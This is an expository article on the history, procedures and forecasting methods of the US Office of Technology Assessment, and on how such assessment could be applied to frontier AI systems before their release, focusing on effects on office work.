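# Technology assessment in the tradition of the US Office of Technology Assessment, and its use for frontier AI before deployment

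## What technology assessment is and why Congress created an office for it

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's probable effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions about it. The term came into use in the United States in the late 1960s. Its best-known practitioner was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Parliaments in Europe and elsewhere built their own offices. Legislators who now want to know how advanced artificial intelligence will affect their societies, before the systems are in use, can draw on OTA's long record of attempting the same thing with other technologies.

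The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency with a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them professional researchers, by its own account in *The OTA Legacy*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 OTA publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The agency's appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, a little under a fourfold rise after inflation. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed it, with three members from each party in each chamber, so that neither party could win a vote alone. Congress never repealed the founding statute, which still appears in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024).

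### The meaning of the term

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the new office the "basic function" of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology, but did not formally define technology assessment. The office was to trace cause and effect "where possible", compare the impacts of alternative methods and programs, and identify areas that needed more research. Congress was asking for likely impacts rather than firm predictions, and for benefits as well as dangers.

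Later definitions specify which effects matter. In 1976 Joseph Coates, an early theorist of the field, defined technology assessment as policy studies that emphasize consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". IAIA's *Technology Assessment*, a page of the International Association for Impact Assessment, still uses his definition. In 1971 Coates had used television to illustrate how hard such effects are to foresee. In his example, people with a set at home went to fewer clubs and saw less of their neighbours, became isolated and relied more on their spouses for company, and eventually divorced more often. The example shows the kind of effect assessors look for, one that arises from how people rearrange their lives around a device. It is a weak explanation of divorce, since each step has other possible causes, and IAIA's *Technology Assessment* acknowledges that cause and effect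 are hard to establish even in hindsight.

Testing a television set would not have revealed any of that, which is why IAIA distinguishes technology assessment from the comparison of existing products, such as printers, that goes by the same name. Auditing differs from technology assessment in its timing. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who helped to write the 1972 law, told the House that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, did its examinations "after the fact, after the water is over the dam". That office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has since begun doing technology assessments too, and GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) distinguishes them from its audits. The audits often end in recommendations, whereas the assessments may offer policy options, which are courses of action that policymakers could consider but that GAO does not endorse.

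A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe particular harms are. A technology assessment may well include one, but its scope is broader. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who did the most to create OTA, wanted assessors to look for desirable and uncertain consequences too, and to explain how each available policy would affect them.

People have disputed technology assessment's boundary with forecasting more than its other boundaries. Daddario wrote in 1967 that assessment "is not technological forecasting or program planning", because it uses prediction only to expose what might follow from a choice. In 1970, President Nixon's National Goals Research Staff described it as "nothing more than a systematic planning or forecasting process". Current usage is closer to Daddario's view. *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development* (Plekhanov and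 Lim, 2025), a United Nations report, associates assessment with imminent choices and regulation, and foresight with long-range strategy, though it adds that the two now overlap and share tools.

These disagreements affect how one should judge OTA. Among the documents that the Congressional Research Service collects, the most demanding standard came from the Service's own predecessor, which wanted assessors to foresee the catastrophic consequences of every new technology and somebody to avoid them before the technology became entrenched. No office could do that. Daddario asked for much less. He wanted assessors to concentrate on consequences that they could predict "with a useful degree of probability", mostly short-term ones that natural science could measure. He considered shifts in values and attitudes important but outside the main task, so an assessment could miss a great deal of social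 change and still meet his standard. That standard is reasonable for a pesticide but less suitable for AI, because many of the effects people worry about, on work, habits and belief, are of the kind he left outside the main task.

### Why Congress wanted its own source of advice

Congress also had to approve research budgets that it could not evaluate, and this problem was probably more important politically than concern about technology's side effects. Federal spending on research grew quickly in the early 1960s, above all on the space program. Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had "to take a great deal on faith". Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska objected that committees took their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Bartlett introduced a bill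 for a congressional science office that August, but it never reached the floor.

According to the historian Gregory Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), the House science committee then set up a subcommittee under Daddario to find out what advice Congress needed. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, testified at its first hearings that the executive branch's activities had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with them. A 1964 staff study nevertheless recommended making better use of existing bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences, and did not propose a new agency.

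Daddario also wanted to steer technology and limit the damage it did, particularly to the environment. The idea of "technology assessment" grew out of this aim in 1966. His first bill, in 1967, proposed a board to identify the undesirable by-products of applied research "in advance of their crystallization". Public fights over a supersonic airliner and an anti-ballistic missile system drew attention to the idea, but they also made it look like regulation, and hostile industry figures began to talk of "technology arrestment". Daddario answered that the committee had no plan to regulate every gadget. From then on, as Kunkle shows, the sponsors put more emphasis on independent information and less on controlling technology.

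The House debate of February 1972 was largely about power. Mosher told members that the expertise of the executive agencies left them "constantly outmanned and outgunned". H. R. Gross of Iowa called the proposed office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office could not hire the few people required. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the bill gave the president four appointments to the governing board, which by his count would let the executive control it by seven votes to four. The House accepted his amendment to give every voting seat to members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 to 118. A conference with the Senate settled on the even party split.

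Kunkle infers that the bill would have failed without this appeal to congressional independence. The speeches and the success of Brooks's amendment support this inference. But the margin was wide and Republicans divided almost equally (76 for, 79 against), so it is hard to be sure what decided the vote. It seems clear that many who voted for OTA wanted expert staff of their own and cared less about early warnings.

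### Early warning and advice on pending bills

The statute included both aims. It refers to "early indications", and it also declares that Congress would use the office's information as one factor in assessing "matters pending before the Congress". Kunkle's encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* calls this combination "uneasy". A warning is most useful before anyone has drafted a bill, but at that stage no committee has a reason to ask for one. The office must therefore choose the subject itself, and must sometimes raise an alarm that powerful members would prefer not to hear. Advice on a pending bill, by contrast, answers a question a committee has already asked, and it loses most of its value after the vote.

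Under the Act, a committee chair, the Board, or the director "in consultation with the Board" could start a study. The director could therefore in principle issue warnings without being asked, but in practice the Board controlled the agenda. Its first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, asked for OTA's first report, on generic drugs, to resolve contradictory testimony before his own subcommittee. The Board approved the study without waiting for the outside advisory council to meet, and Daddario, by then OTA's director, went along. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up the office's own list of priorities and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, surveyed committees on their needs and stayed for fourteen years.

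Kunkle concludes that OTA's work never came close to the broad monitoring its founders had planned. That may be slightly too strong, because a committee can ask a long-range question, and the Congressional Research Service notes that OTA also scanned for possible future paths of science and technology. Congress was also not alone in focusing on existing problems. A survey for the National Science Foundation, which a speaker described to the American Bar Association in 1975, found that roughly nine in ten technology assessments had begun with a problem. Only about one in ten had begun because somebody developed a new technology and wanted to know its impact, which is how an assessment of AI before release would begin.

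### The Collingridge dilemma

Some critics thought technology assessment was hopeless. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that it was "conceptually impossible" because societies are too complex for any committee to work out the direct and derivative effects of a technology, even one already in use. He thought Congress should let markets guide technology and charge polluters a fee. But whoever sets the fee must know something about the harm, and a study can improve a decision without tracing every effect. Ruff's doubt about foresight was still serious, and it took a sharper form a decade later.

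In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can still change it but cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then people have bought the machines, built businesses around them and acquired reasons to defend them.

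An office that promises "early indications" has to overcome the first half of this dilemma, and Collingridge would probably have doubted that it could. Genus and Stirling point out that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies, which mostly concern the second half. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems made of many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. On this view, an assessor should spend less effort predicting what a technology will do and more effort examining how hard it would be to reverse.

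*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Regulators can understand a new technology's risks early when it does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but competent organizations run a limited number of facilities or highly standardized designs, and can build precaution into them. Control has gone worst where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people and governments respond, and where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. According to the article, technology assessment has rarely achieved its aim of informing collective decisions about risk in advance, and has often drifted toward easier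 questions.

### Two questions about frontier AI

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, at or near the highest current capability. Such systems fit the article's difficult cases fairly well, because their makers do not fix their uses in advance and much of the risk depends on what other people do with them. As with nuclear power, few organizations build them, but the use of a released system can spread far beyond its developer.

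"Pre-deployment" means the period before a developer releases a system to outside users, even if the developer's own staff already use it. In Collingridge's terms, the system is easier to control at this stage than it will be later, but its effects are harder to know. Assessors can still learn something about those effects by studying the system's predecessors, since there are usually some in use.

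It is easy to confuse the question of what a system can do with the question of what will happen if people use systems like it widely. If testers establish that a model writes reliable software, they have answered the first question, at least for the tasks they tried. Whether companies then hire fewer programmers or commission far more software depends on prices, customers, the law and what competitors do, so further testing of the model will not settle it. Assessors still need to answer the first question, because if they are wrong about what the system can do, they will probably be wrong about its effects.

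OTA studied the consequences of technologies and relied on others to learn what those technologies could do. Daddario had written in 1967 that uncertain effects would generally call for "experimentation and pilot projects", yet Congress barred the office from operating its own laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Instead, it required every executive department to give OTA information on request. This arrangement made sense when so many of the proposals before Congress came from the executive branch, but it gives an assessor much less leverage over a private AI developer. The Act's only means of compelling a company is a subpoena from the Board, which requires a majority of the Board's members. When the Board is evenly divided between the parties, that majority must include at least one member from each.

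## From a committee's request to a published report

The Board's routine business, which had little to do with subpoenas, was deciding which studies OTA would carry out and, a year or two later, whether to release them. OTA's staff did most of their work between those two decisions, but some important choices came before the first.

### Requests and approval

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with conversations between its staff and a committee's members and aides, followed by a formal request, according to the process chart OTA left behind in 1995. The Act let a committee chair make a request alone, but a ranking minority member, the senior member of the smaller party on a committee, could ask only through the chair. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* explains, though, that in practice the chair and the ranking member requested most studies together,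 and that many studies had the support of more than one committee.

OTA often received more requests than it could take on. Its staff checked whether they had the resources, whether OTA could provide the information effectively, and whether interest in the subject was "broad and bipartisan". The test of bipartisan interest protected the agency, which would probably have lost one party's goodwill by doing a study that only the other wanted, whatever the findings. It also made early warning harder, because a danger that only two or three members had noticed would have had trouble passing the test.

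The director then took proposals to the Board. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's report on fiscal 1993, the Board authorized each project and allocated money for it. The money came from OTA's own appropriation, so a committee could have a large study done without paying for it. To avoid duplicating work, OTA and the other congressional support agencies listed their current projects in a shared directory published every two weeks.

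### Staff, panel and reviewers

OTA's own employees researched and wrote the reports. About 40% of its roughly 130 researchers, or around 50 people, held temporary appointments for particular studies and could expect to leave when those studies ended. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five of the agency's staff, also counts about 130 analysts at the end of 1992.

Temporary appointments brought in specialists whom OTA did not have enough work to employ permanently. They probably also helped the agency stay within a staffing limit set by Congress. The Congressional Research Service found that annual spending laws capped OTA at 143 "staff employees" from fiscal 1985 to fiscal 1995. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* lists about 145 permanent and 50 to 60 temporary staff in 1984, which together make up the commonly cited total of about 200.

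Contractors did case studies and analysed data. OTA hired them early, partly to help its staff work out what the study should cover, but hiring them before the scope was settled contributed to overruns. In 1979 senators complained that many contracts had run over time or budget, and OTA replied that most of the overruns came from changes in the scope of the work.

For each major study, OTA also set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. *Policy Analysis at OTA* includes the panel in its definition of a full report. The panel met two or three times, and its members suggested other ways to approach the subject, read documents and criticized drafts near the end. Separate workshops dealt with technical questions.

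OTA's figures for the number of outsiders involved do not agree. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* puts the number of panelists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year. In a statement that opens OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Representative Amo Houghton, the Board's last chairman, put it at no fewer than several hundred a year and as many as 1,500 in some years. Forty projects with panels of 17 would need 680 panelists, and workshops could easily double that. The lower range therefore looks more plausible for people who attended meetings, and the higher figure may include reviewers and people the staff interviewed.

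OTA staff and outside experts reviewed each draft, usually in several rounds. After the director approved the final text, it went to the Board for authorization. OTA then sent the report to the committees that had requested it, sent a summary to every member of Congress, and published the full report. The Act allowed the Board to withhold material from the public on security grounds or under Freedom of Information Act exemptions, one of which covers trade secrets. Some of OTA's smaller papers did not follow this process. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Heritage Foundation questioned OTA's balance in 1984 and was particularly concerned about products that the Board had neither requested nor reviewed.

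### What a study cost

According to Houghton, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) started about 20 projects a year. Dividing its 1995 appropriation of $21.3 million by 20 gives a little over $1 million per project, or about $1.7 million in 2019 dollars. OTA had just over 41 projects in progress during fiscal 1993, which at the 1995 budget comes to about half a million dollars a year for each. A full assessment could take two years, which would bring its total cost to about $1 million.

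The average is still crude. OTA undertook only 14 new studies in fiscal 1993, and dividing by 14 raises the average to about $1.5 million. It completed 50 reports that year, since a single assessment could produce several publications, and dividing by 50 lowers the average to about $430,000. The appropriation also paid for testimony to committees, which OTA gave more than once a week at its busiest, and for staff to brief members, answer questions and run a publishing operation.

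Some of the cost never appeared in OTA's budget, because the Act allowed it to use unpaid helpers and cover their travel. If OTA had paid every panelist and reviewer consultants' rates, the bill would have been much larger. The $1 million also excludes in-house testing of the technology, since OTA had no laboratories. An office that had to test AI systems itself would need more.

### Why panels did not have to agree

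OTA looked for panel members who disagreed, did not try to bring them to a common view, and took full responsibility for the report. The staff could therefore get advice from people who would never have signed the same document. A union official and an employer, for example, could each explain where a draft was wrong, but neither had a veto. If OTA had needed both signatures, it would probably have had to limit the report to statements weak enough for both to accept.

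The National Academies, private bodies that have advised the federal government on science since 1863, generally make recommendations instead. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, wrote in 2006 that they try to bring diverse experts to a consensus on what Congress should do. He argued that many members of Congress "do not want to be told what to do" and want a trustworthy account of their options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, so that they can decide for themselves.

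Peha's argument is persuasive when the dispute is about values, as it often is in legislation, but less so when Congress mainly needs to know whether something is true. If a committee of leading scientists agrees that a device will not work, their agreement is useful evidence, and a list of options is a poor substitute for it.

OTA also left the weighing of evidence to its staff. Readers could see who had sat on a report's panel, but not who had objected or to what. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, complained that OTA sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity and obscured the value judgments involved in framing a study. The complaint has some merit, and OTA could easily have addressed part of it by printing the panelists' main objections at the back of each report.

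### "The Electronic Supervisor"

A study of office computers shows how the procedure worked in practice. In June 1985 Don Edwards, a California Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights, wrote to OTA's director, John Gibbons, to ask for a study of developments in information technology and of how law, or the technology itself, might protect privacy and other civil liberties. The House Committee on Government Operations also wrote, worried about secret recording of telephone calls and the abuse of federal communications systems. Both letters appear in OTA's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987). The Act mentions only the chairs of full committees, and Edwards chaired a subcommittee, but the second letter came from the chair of a full committee.

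OTA turned these broad requests into two reports. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* was about the security of electronic information. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) was about employers who used computers to measure their workers, for example by counting keystrokes or timing telephone calls. So a committee that had asked about abuse of the government's own systems received a study largely about private offices. That was a defensible reading of the requests, since the same equipment was spreading through government and private offices. It also shows how much OTA's staff could shape a question after a committee had asked it.

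Charles Wilk directed a project staff of six, and Karen Bandy was the principal author. Nearly the same people produced both reports. The advisory panel had 17 members under Granger Morgan, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Three came from the computer and telephone equipment makers IBM, Rolm and Digital Equipment. Others came from the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal employees' union and 9 to 5, an association of working women. The rest included officials from New York and California, lawyers, consultants, a researcher from the Rand Corporation and Gary Marx, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

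The team relied on evidence from outside the panel. Alan Westin, a contractor, drew on visits and interviews at 110 public and private offices. His subcontractor, Elaine Eisenman, collected the views of 365 employees and 27 supervisors at six private workplaces, three with unions and three without. Another contractor interviewed 41 monitored workers at five sites. OTA's staff did interviews covering 35 work locations and added questions to a consulting firm's survey of 45 large companies in the New York area. A group of unions contributed 34 case examples, which OTA cited as the unions' own material.

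All this gave OTA a good picture of how employers used monitoring. It estimated that employers evaluated around 6 million office workers partly or entirely on computer statistics. It could not establish whether monitoring made people ill, because existing research had not separated the effects of monitoring from those of workload, job design or lighting. OTA told Congress that legislation to prevent stress might therefore be premature.

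OTA listed 52 outside reviewers and other contributors, and five reviewers from its own staff. By a rough count of affiliations, close to 20 of the outsiders came from unions or union bodies, and about six from large companies or their trade association. The panel was more evenly balanced, so a critic alleging bias would have had a stronger case citing the reviewers than the panel. Still, the list does not prove that the report leaned toward labour, because reviewers could only comment and some of those listed may only have supplied information.

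The report set out three policy options. Congress could leave the matter to employers and workers. It could find out whether monitoring was a health hazard and consider regulating it if so. Or it could fill gaps in the law, either with general rights at work or with narrow rules on particular practices. OTA also raised objections to its own options. For example, it argued for doing nothing on the grounds that low morale and high turnover should discourage employers from harsh monitoring, but added that turnover does little harm in many routine jobs and that some employers gain from it because they pay less in pensions and salary increases. OTA recommended none of the three options, and noted under the list of panelists that they did not necessarily endorse the report.

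OTA published *The Electronic Supervisor* in September 1987, 27 months after Edwards wrote his letter, so the usual estimate of one to two years for an assessment seems to leave out some of the time that a committee spent waiting. Even so, the report was early relative to legislation on computer monitoring. Edwards had a bill before Congress to make employers sound a tone when they listened in on calls, but no bill then pending dealt with monitoring by computer, according to *Growing concern about privacy on the job* in The Christian Science Monitor.

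### A frontier AI question

Suppose Congress wanted to know what would happen to junior office jobs if employers could buy AI systems that do several days of such work without supervision. This question follows naturally from the 1987 study.

Finding someone to request the study should be fairly easy, because the committees responsible for labour, commerce, science and the courts would all have some claim to the subject, and OTA's staff liked requests with several sponsors. Timing is a bigger problem. Before a system's release, its developer may be the only one who knows what it can do and when it will go on sale, in which case no committee chair would know to ask about it. A chair could more realistically request a study of a class of systems that several developers are working toward. Such a study would not depend on one product, so it would also suit a procedure lasting a year or more.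 If no chair wanted to ask, the director could still take the idea to the Board, but either political party could block it there.

Harvard's Ash Center (2024) warns that any new office of this kind would face political polarization and would lack the original's expert networks and institutional norms. Polarization would make the test of bipartisan interest harder to pass. The loss of networks would affect the choice of panel, because a new office with few contacts would be tempted to ask the AI companies whom to consult.

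The 1987 panel is a reasonable model for the membership. Two or three seats would go to rival developers. Employers who might buy the systems, such as banks and insurers, should have at least as many, because they will decide whether to cut jobs or take on more work. Unions and professional bodies would represent the people doing those jobs now. The panel would also need labour economists, independent testers of AI systems, and someone from a state employment agency. It might also include a recent graduate looking for office work, though the 1987 panel had no such member.

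The developers' seats on the panel raise the most difficult problem. In 1987 OTA could find people at universities, in state governments and among customers who understood office computers. The developer's employees hold much of the knowledge about an unreleased AI system. Outside specialists may have received grants, consulting fees or free computing from the same companies, or may still own shares from an earlier job. A panel that excluded all these people would be independent but poorly informed.

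OTA faced a similar situation in *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*. One of the study's main questions was whether the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, should control the standards for protecting civilian computer data. The chief scientist of the NSA's computer security centre had a seat on the panel because of his post, and NSA officials reviewed drafts. OTA still wrote that the arguments for giving the agency a central role were "becoming less convincing". So, at least in this case, the seat did not win the NSA a favourable report. It also did not give OTA access to the agency's files. OTA worked entirely from unclassified material and acknowledged that secrecy hindered its analysis.

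The case suggests that a new office could let AI developers' employees onto a panel, provided that the panel's members do not have to agree. An employee on a consensus committee could hold out for softer wording, but on an OTA panel could only try to persuade the staff, who would also hear from the company's rivals and customers. Rivals are a useful check on claims about one another's products, but a much weaker one where the whole industry has the same interest, as it might in playing down job losses.

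An AI study would need stricter disclosure rules than OTA's. The list of panelists in *The Electronic Supervisor* gives each person's job and employer but nothing about other income. It describes one member as a "consultant" and another as the president of a firm called RCI, without naming the clients of either. The office should publish every panelist's recent payments, research funding and shareholdings connected with the companies under study.

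It should also keep its advisers separate from the people who produce the analysis. Gary Marx sat on the 1987 panel and was also one of the study's contractors, so he could comment on a report that drew on his own work. This was a minor problem because the study had so many other sources, but it would be serious if a contractor with a grant from an AI company estimated how many jobs the company's product would replace. Contractors and at least some of the outside reviewers should have no financial tie to the developers, even if this means hiring economists who know less about the technology and giving them time to learn.

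The temporary researchers probably matter most, because they would write the report. An office that hired two-fifths of its researchers for single studies would recruit some from AI companies, and some of those would hope to go back. The 1972 Act barred the director and deputy director, but not the analysts, from having any other job and from holding office in an organization that had a contract with OTA. A new office could make its temporary staff sell their shares in AI companies and agree to wait a year or two after a study before working for a company they had studied. It would lose some good candidates that way, particularly since the companies can pay far more than Congress.

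## Methods for anticipating consequences

Researchers assessing a technology need a way to work out its probable effects from a description of it. In the early 1970s, it still seemed possible that one procedure would work for every technology.

### The search for a standard procedure

The best-known attempt came from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research company that worked mostly for the federal government. In 1971 it gave the White House's science office a seven-step method. A team first defined its task, described the technology, and wrote down its assumptions about the society that would use it. The team then identified the areas of life the technology might affect and made a preliminary analysis of the impacts. Next it listed actions that governments or others could take, and finally it completed the impact analysis. MITRE tried the method on five subjects, including car emissions,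 computer networks and sea farming.

It makes sense to consider possible government responses in the last steps, before completing the analysis, because a technology's effects depend partly on those responses. But a team could follow all seven steps and still not know how to find out whether, for example, computer networks would put bank clerks out of work.

From 1971 to 1977 the National Science Foundation funded 43 technology assessments, and that work would probably have turned up a standard method if one existed. In May 1994 Peter Blair, an assistant director of OTA, told a meeting of assessment institutions in Bergen, Norway, that a consensus had emerged from OTA's first two decades that "it is impossible to reduce technology assessment to a formula". He said that methods varied a great deal within OTA, and that OTA's overall approach was only one of many.

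OTA had a standard procedure for choosing participants and checking drafts, but it left the reasoning in between to each team. This flexibility is easy to defend, since a study of biological pest control needs different evidence from a study of telecommunications policy. But it also made weak reasoning harder to catch, because reviewers had no standard steps to check it against.

OTA's studies had to be understandable to congressional staff as well as sound in method. In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalled that contractors had written several of the early studies as technical reports, which were too abstract for congressional staff to absorb easily. OTA's own staff took over the writing and added the policy context.

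### OTA's review of its own analysis

In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment conducted an internal review to assess the quality of its reasoning. The review covered 18 full reports, two from each of the agency's nine programs. Two reviewers read each report, one of them interviewed its project director, and the team scored it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The team also consulted 17 current and former congressional aides from both parties. Four wrote critiques of three reports each, and the other 13 gave telephone interviews. Program managers had picked the 18 reports as examples of good policy analysis, so the faults the reviewers found were probably more common in the rest of the agency's work.

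The reports explained problems much better than they analysed solutions, scoring an average of 3.8 for the first and 2.8 for the second. Eight of the 18 contained little or no analysis of their own policy options, such as what each would cost, whether it would work and what side effects it might have. Only nine compared one option with another. Five listed more than 20 options. Almost all the aides thought OTA should analyse any option it presented, and some said it should otherwise list none.

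The reason became clearer when the reviewers asked project directors how they had arrived at their options. The two most common answers, each given by about half of the directors, were staff brainstorming and the director "sitting and thinking". To describe the problem in their reports, half of the teams had used workshops and half had used literature reviews, but only about a fifth had done any quantitative analysis. Few had used scenarios or any other formal technique for looking ahead.

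Thirteen of the reports started from a problem that Congress wanted to fix, and five started from a technology whose implications it wanted to understand. The problem-driven reports scored 4.1 for their account of the issue and 3.0 for their options, compared with 3.1 and 2.3 for the technology-driven ones. The reviewers were cautious about such a small sample, but suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to understand than future ones. An assessment of an AI system before its release would start from the technology, which puts it in the lower-scoring group.

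Still, one of the best reports in the sample was technology-driven. *Critical Connections*, a study of new communications technologies that took about three years, offered about ten options in each of five policy areas, including access and security. The options ranged from very little federal involvement to a great deal. The report also identified which options suited readers who saw communication as a market commodity, as a source of economic growth, or as basic equipment for a society, so readers with different values could use the same analysis.

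The reviewers had less success in measuring objectivity. They and the former aides both read ten of the same reports, and each group found lapses in five of them. But the groups agreed on only four reports, two with lapses and two without, while two groups that each picked five at random would agree on five on average. People who praised or attacked OTA's objectivity may often have been talking about different things.

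The review ended with 11 options for OTA's managers and 10 suggestions for project directors. It suggested that directors start drafting policy options early, because several had rushed them in the last few weeks of a study. It also suggested that they work harder on the effects of each option, on who would gain or lose, and on alternatives to federal action. Managers could commission sourcebooks on how well common types of policy had worked, or assign senior staff from other programs to follow each study. They could also experiment with shorter assessments, since one good report, on exploring the Moon and Mars, had taken only about six person-months.

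None of these 21 proposals involved adopting a forecasting technique. That was reasonable if the main fault was that nobody had examined the options properly. The proposals would have been less help to the technology-driven studies, which had to describe effects that did not yet exist.

### Trend extrapolation

The simplest technique is to extend a series of past measurements into the future. Analysts often plot the logarithm of the quantity, because steady percentage growth then forms a straight line that they can extend. If something doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over a two-year assessment, a doubling time of eight months means eightfold growth and a doubling time of four months means 64-fold growth, so an analyst who mistakes one for the other is wrong about the outcome by a factor of eight.

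Growth also tends to slow as it approaches some limit, which is very hard to estimate from early data. A common model of this is the logistic curve, *y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t*−*t*₀))), in which *K* is the limit, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the time when *y* reaches half of *K*. While *y* is far below *K*, the curve is almost identical to an exponential curve, which has no limit.

Trends in test scores have a more basic limitation for technology assessment, because they show only what a system can do and not what follows from its use. Assessors could extrapolate sales or hiring instead, but an unreleased product has no sales, so they would have to use figures for its predecessors and assume that the new system will spread in a similar way.

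### Delphi surveys

When there is no data series to extend, assessors can ask experts. Researchers at the Rand Corporation developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s to do this without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. The organizers send the same questions to each expert separately, such as what year a product will go on sale. They then circulate the median answer and the spread, without names, and ask anyone far from the median to explain why. The experts revise their answers, and after two or more rounds the organizers have a central estimate, a range and a set of reasons.

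The range of answers usually narrows between the first round and the last, but this may not be progress. Experts may move toward the median because someone has made a good argument, or because they are tired of defending an unusual view. OTA did not ask its panelists to agree, and organizers could take a similar precaution by publishing the first-round answers beside the last, along with the reasons of those who did not change their answers.

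Adding experts to a panel does not help much if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have pairwise correlation ρ, their average answer is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred experts is about as reliable as that of two independent ones. Correlated errors are a serious concern for frontier AI because many of the people who know most about the next systems work for a few companies and have seen the same internal results.

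### Case studies and historical analogy

OTA used case studies more often than formal forecasting. They appeared in between a third and two-fifths of the reports in the 1993 review. A case study starts from a record of what happened when particular people adopted a technology and explains why it happened. An analogy goes further and assumes that the same cause will operate again with a newer technology.

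How well past cases predict a new technology's effects depends on whether the same cause is at work. OTA's 1987 study of office monitoring found employers timing and counting their clerks' work, which computers had made cheap. Software that summarizes everything a clerk says on the telephone makes more intrusive monitoring cheap, so the old cases are a fairly good guide to how employers might use it. They are a poor guide to job losses, because an AI system that writes letters may replace the typist whose keystrokes the earlier software only counted.

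The main danger with analogies is that people choose the ones that suit them. People who are worried about AI will probably compare it to nuclear power, and others to the spreadsheet. Assessors can limit this by stating which cause they expect to recur, then looking for cases where that cause was present but the predicted effect did not follow. Analogies may also work better for policies than for technologies, because legislatures and courts change more slowly than computers do. Much of the discussion of policy options in *Critical Connections* drew on historical and legal precedents.

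### Scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future that starts from present events, trends and policies. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses a common division into predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a chosen goal). Assessors mostly need the explorative kind. They give scenario writers some facts about the technology and a future date, and get back several stories. A committee can then ask whether a proposed law would still work in each.

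Computer scientists have quickly taken up the scenario method. Barnett and colleagues found 59 research papers that used it on emerging technologies between January 2015 and January 2025. About two appeared each year until 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Of the 59, 21 were mainly about AI. This popularity is weak evidence that scenarios help people foresee consequences, because researchers also use them for other purposes, such as provoking ethical reflection or learning what people want from a technology.

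Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but a reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is likely.

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) tried scenario writing on a large scale, asking 156 residents of the European Union to write about 300 words each on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. A third took part as ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and the rest worked in information technology. The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that appeared to come from a chatbot, which left 119.

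The researchers sorted the harms into ten themes. Almost every story included some decline in the quality of news, and many had journalists losing their jobs. News consumers wrote most about well-being and trust, while mainly the technology workers raised security problems such as hacking. When asked whether a legal duty to disclose the use of AI would change the story, 44% of the technology workers (17 people) expected it to be highly effective, against 34% of the content creators (13 people). These numbers are small, but the groups' different concerns are a good reason to recruit from more than one group.

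None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts regularly list. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions had directed attention to the news. The instructions also asked only for harms, whereas Congress had told OTA to look for benefits as well. The technology workers did not need to know anything about generative AI to qualify, so "experts" is probably too strong a term for them.

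All three groups wrote about disinformation and threats to jobs, which the researchers attributed to the attention both were getting in public debate. The exercise may therefore have measured what the writers had been reading as much as what they could foresee. They wrote in the summer of 2023 and looked five years ahead, so someone could count in 2028 how many of the less familiar harms in their stories had occurred.

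The survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) could help to separate skill at anticipating failures from skill at anticipating their consequences. Some respondents, chosen at random, read only about a use of generative AI and had to think of something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure and had to describe a possible consequence. Someone who does the second task well might still be very bad at the first.

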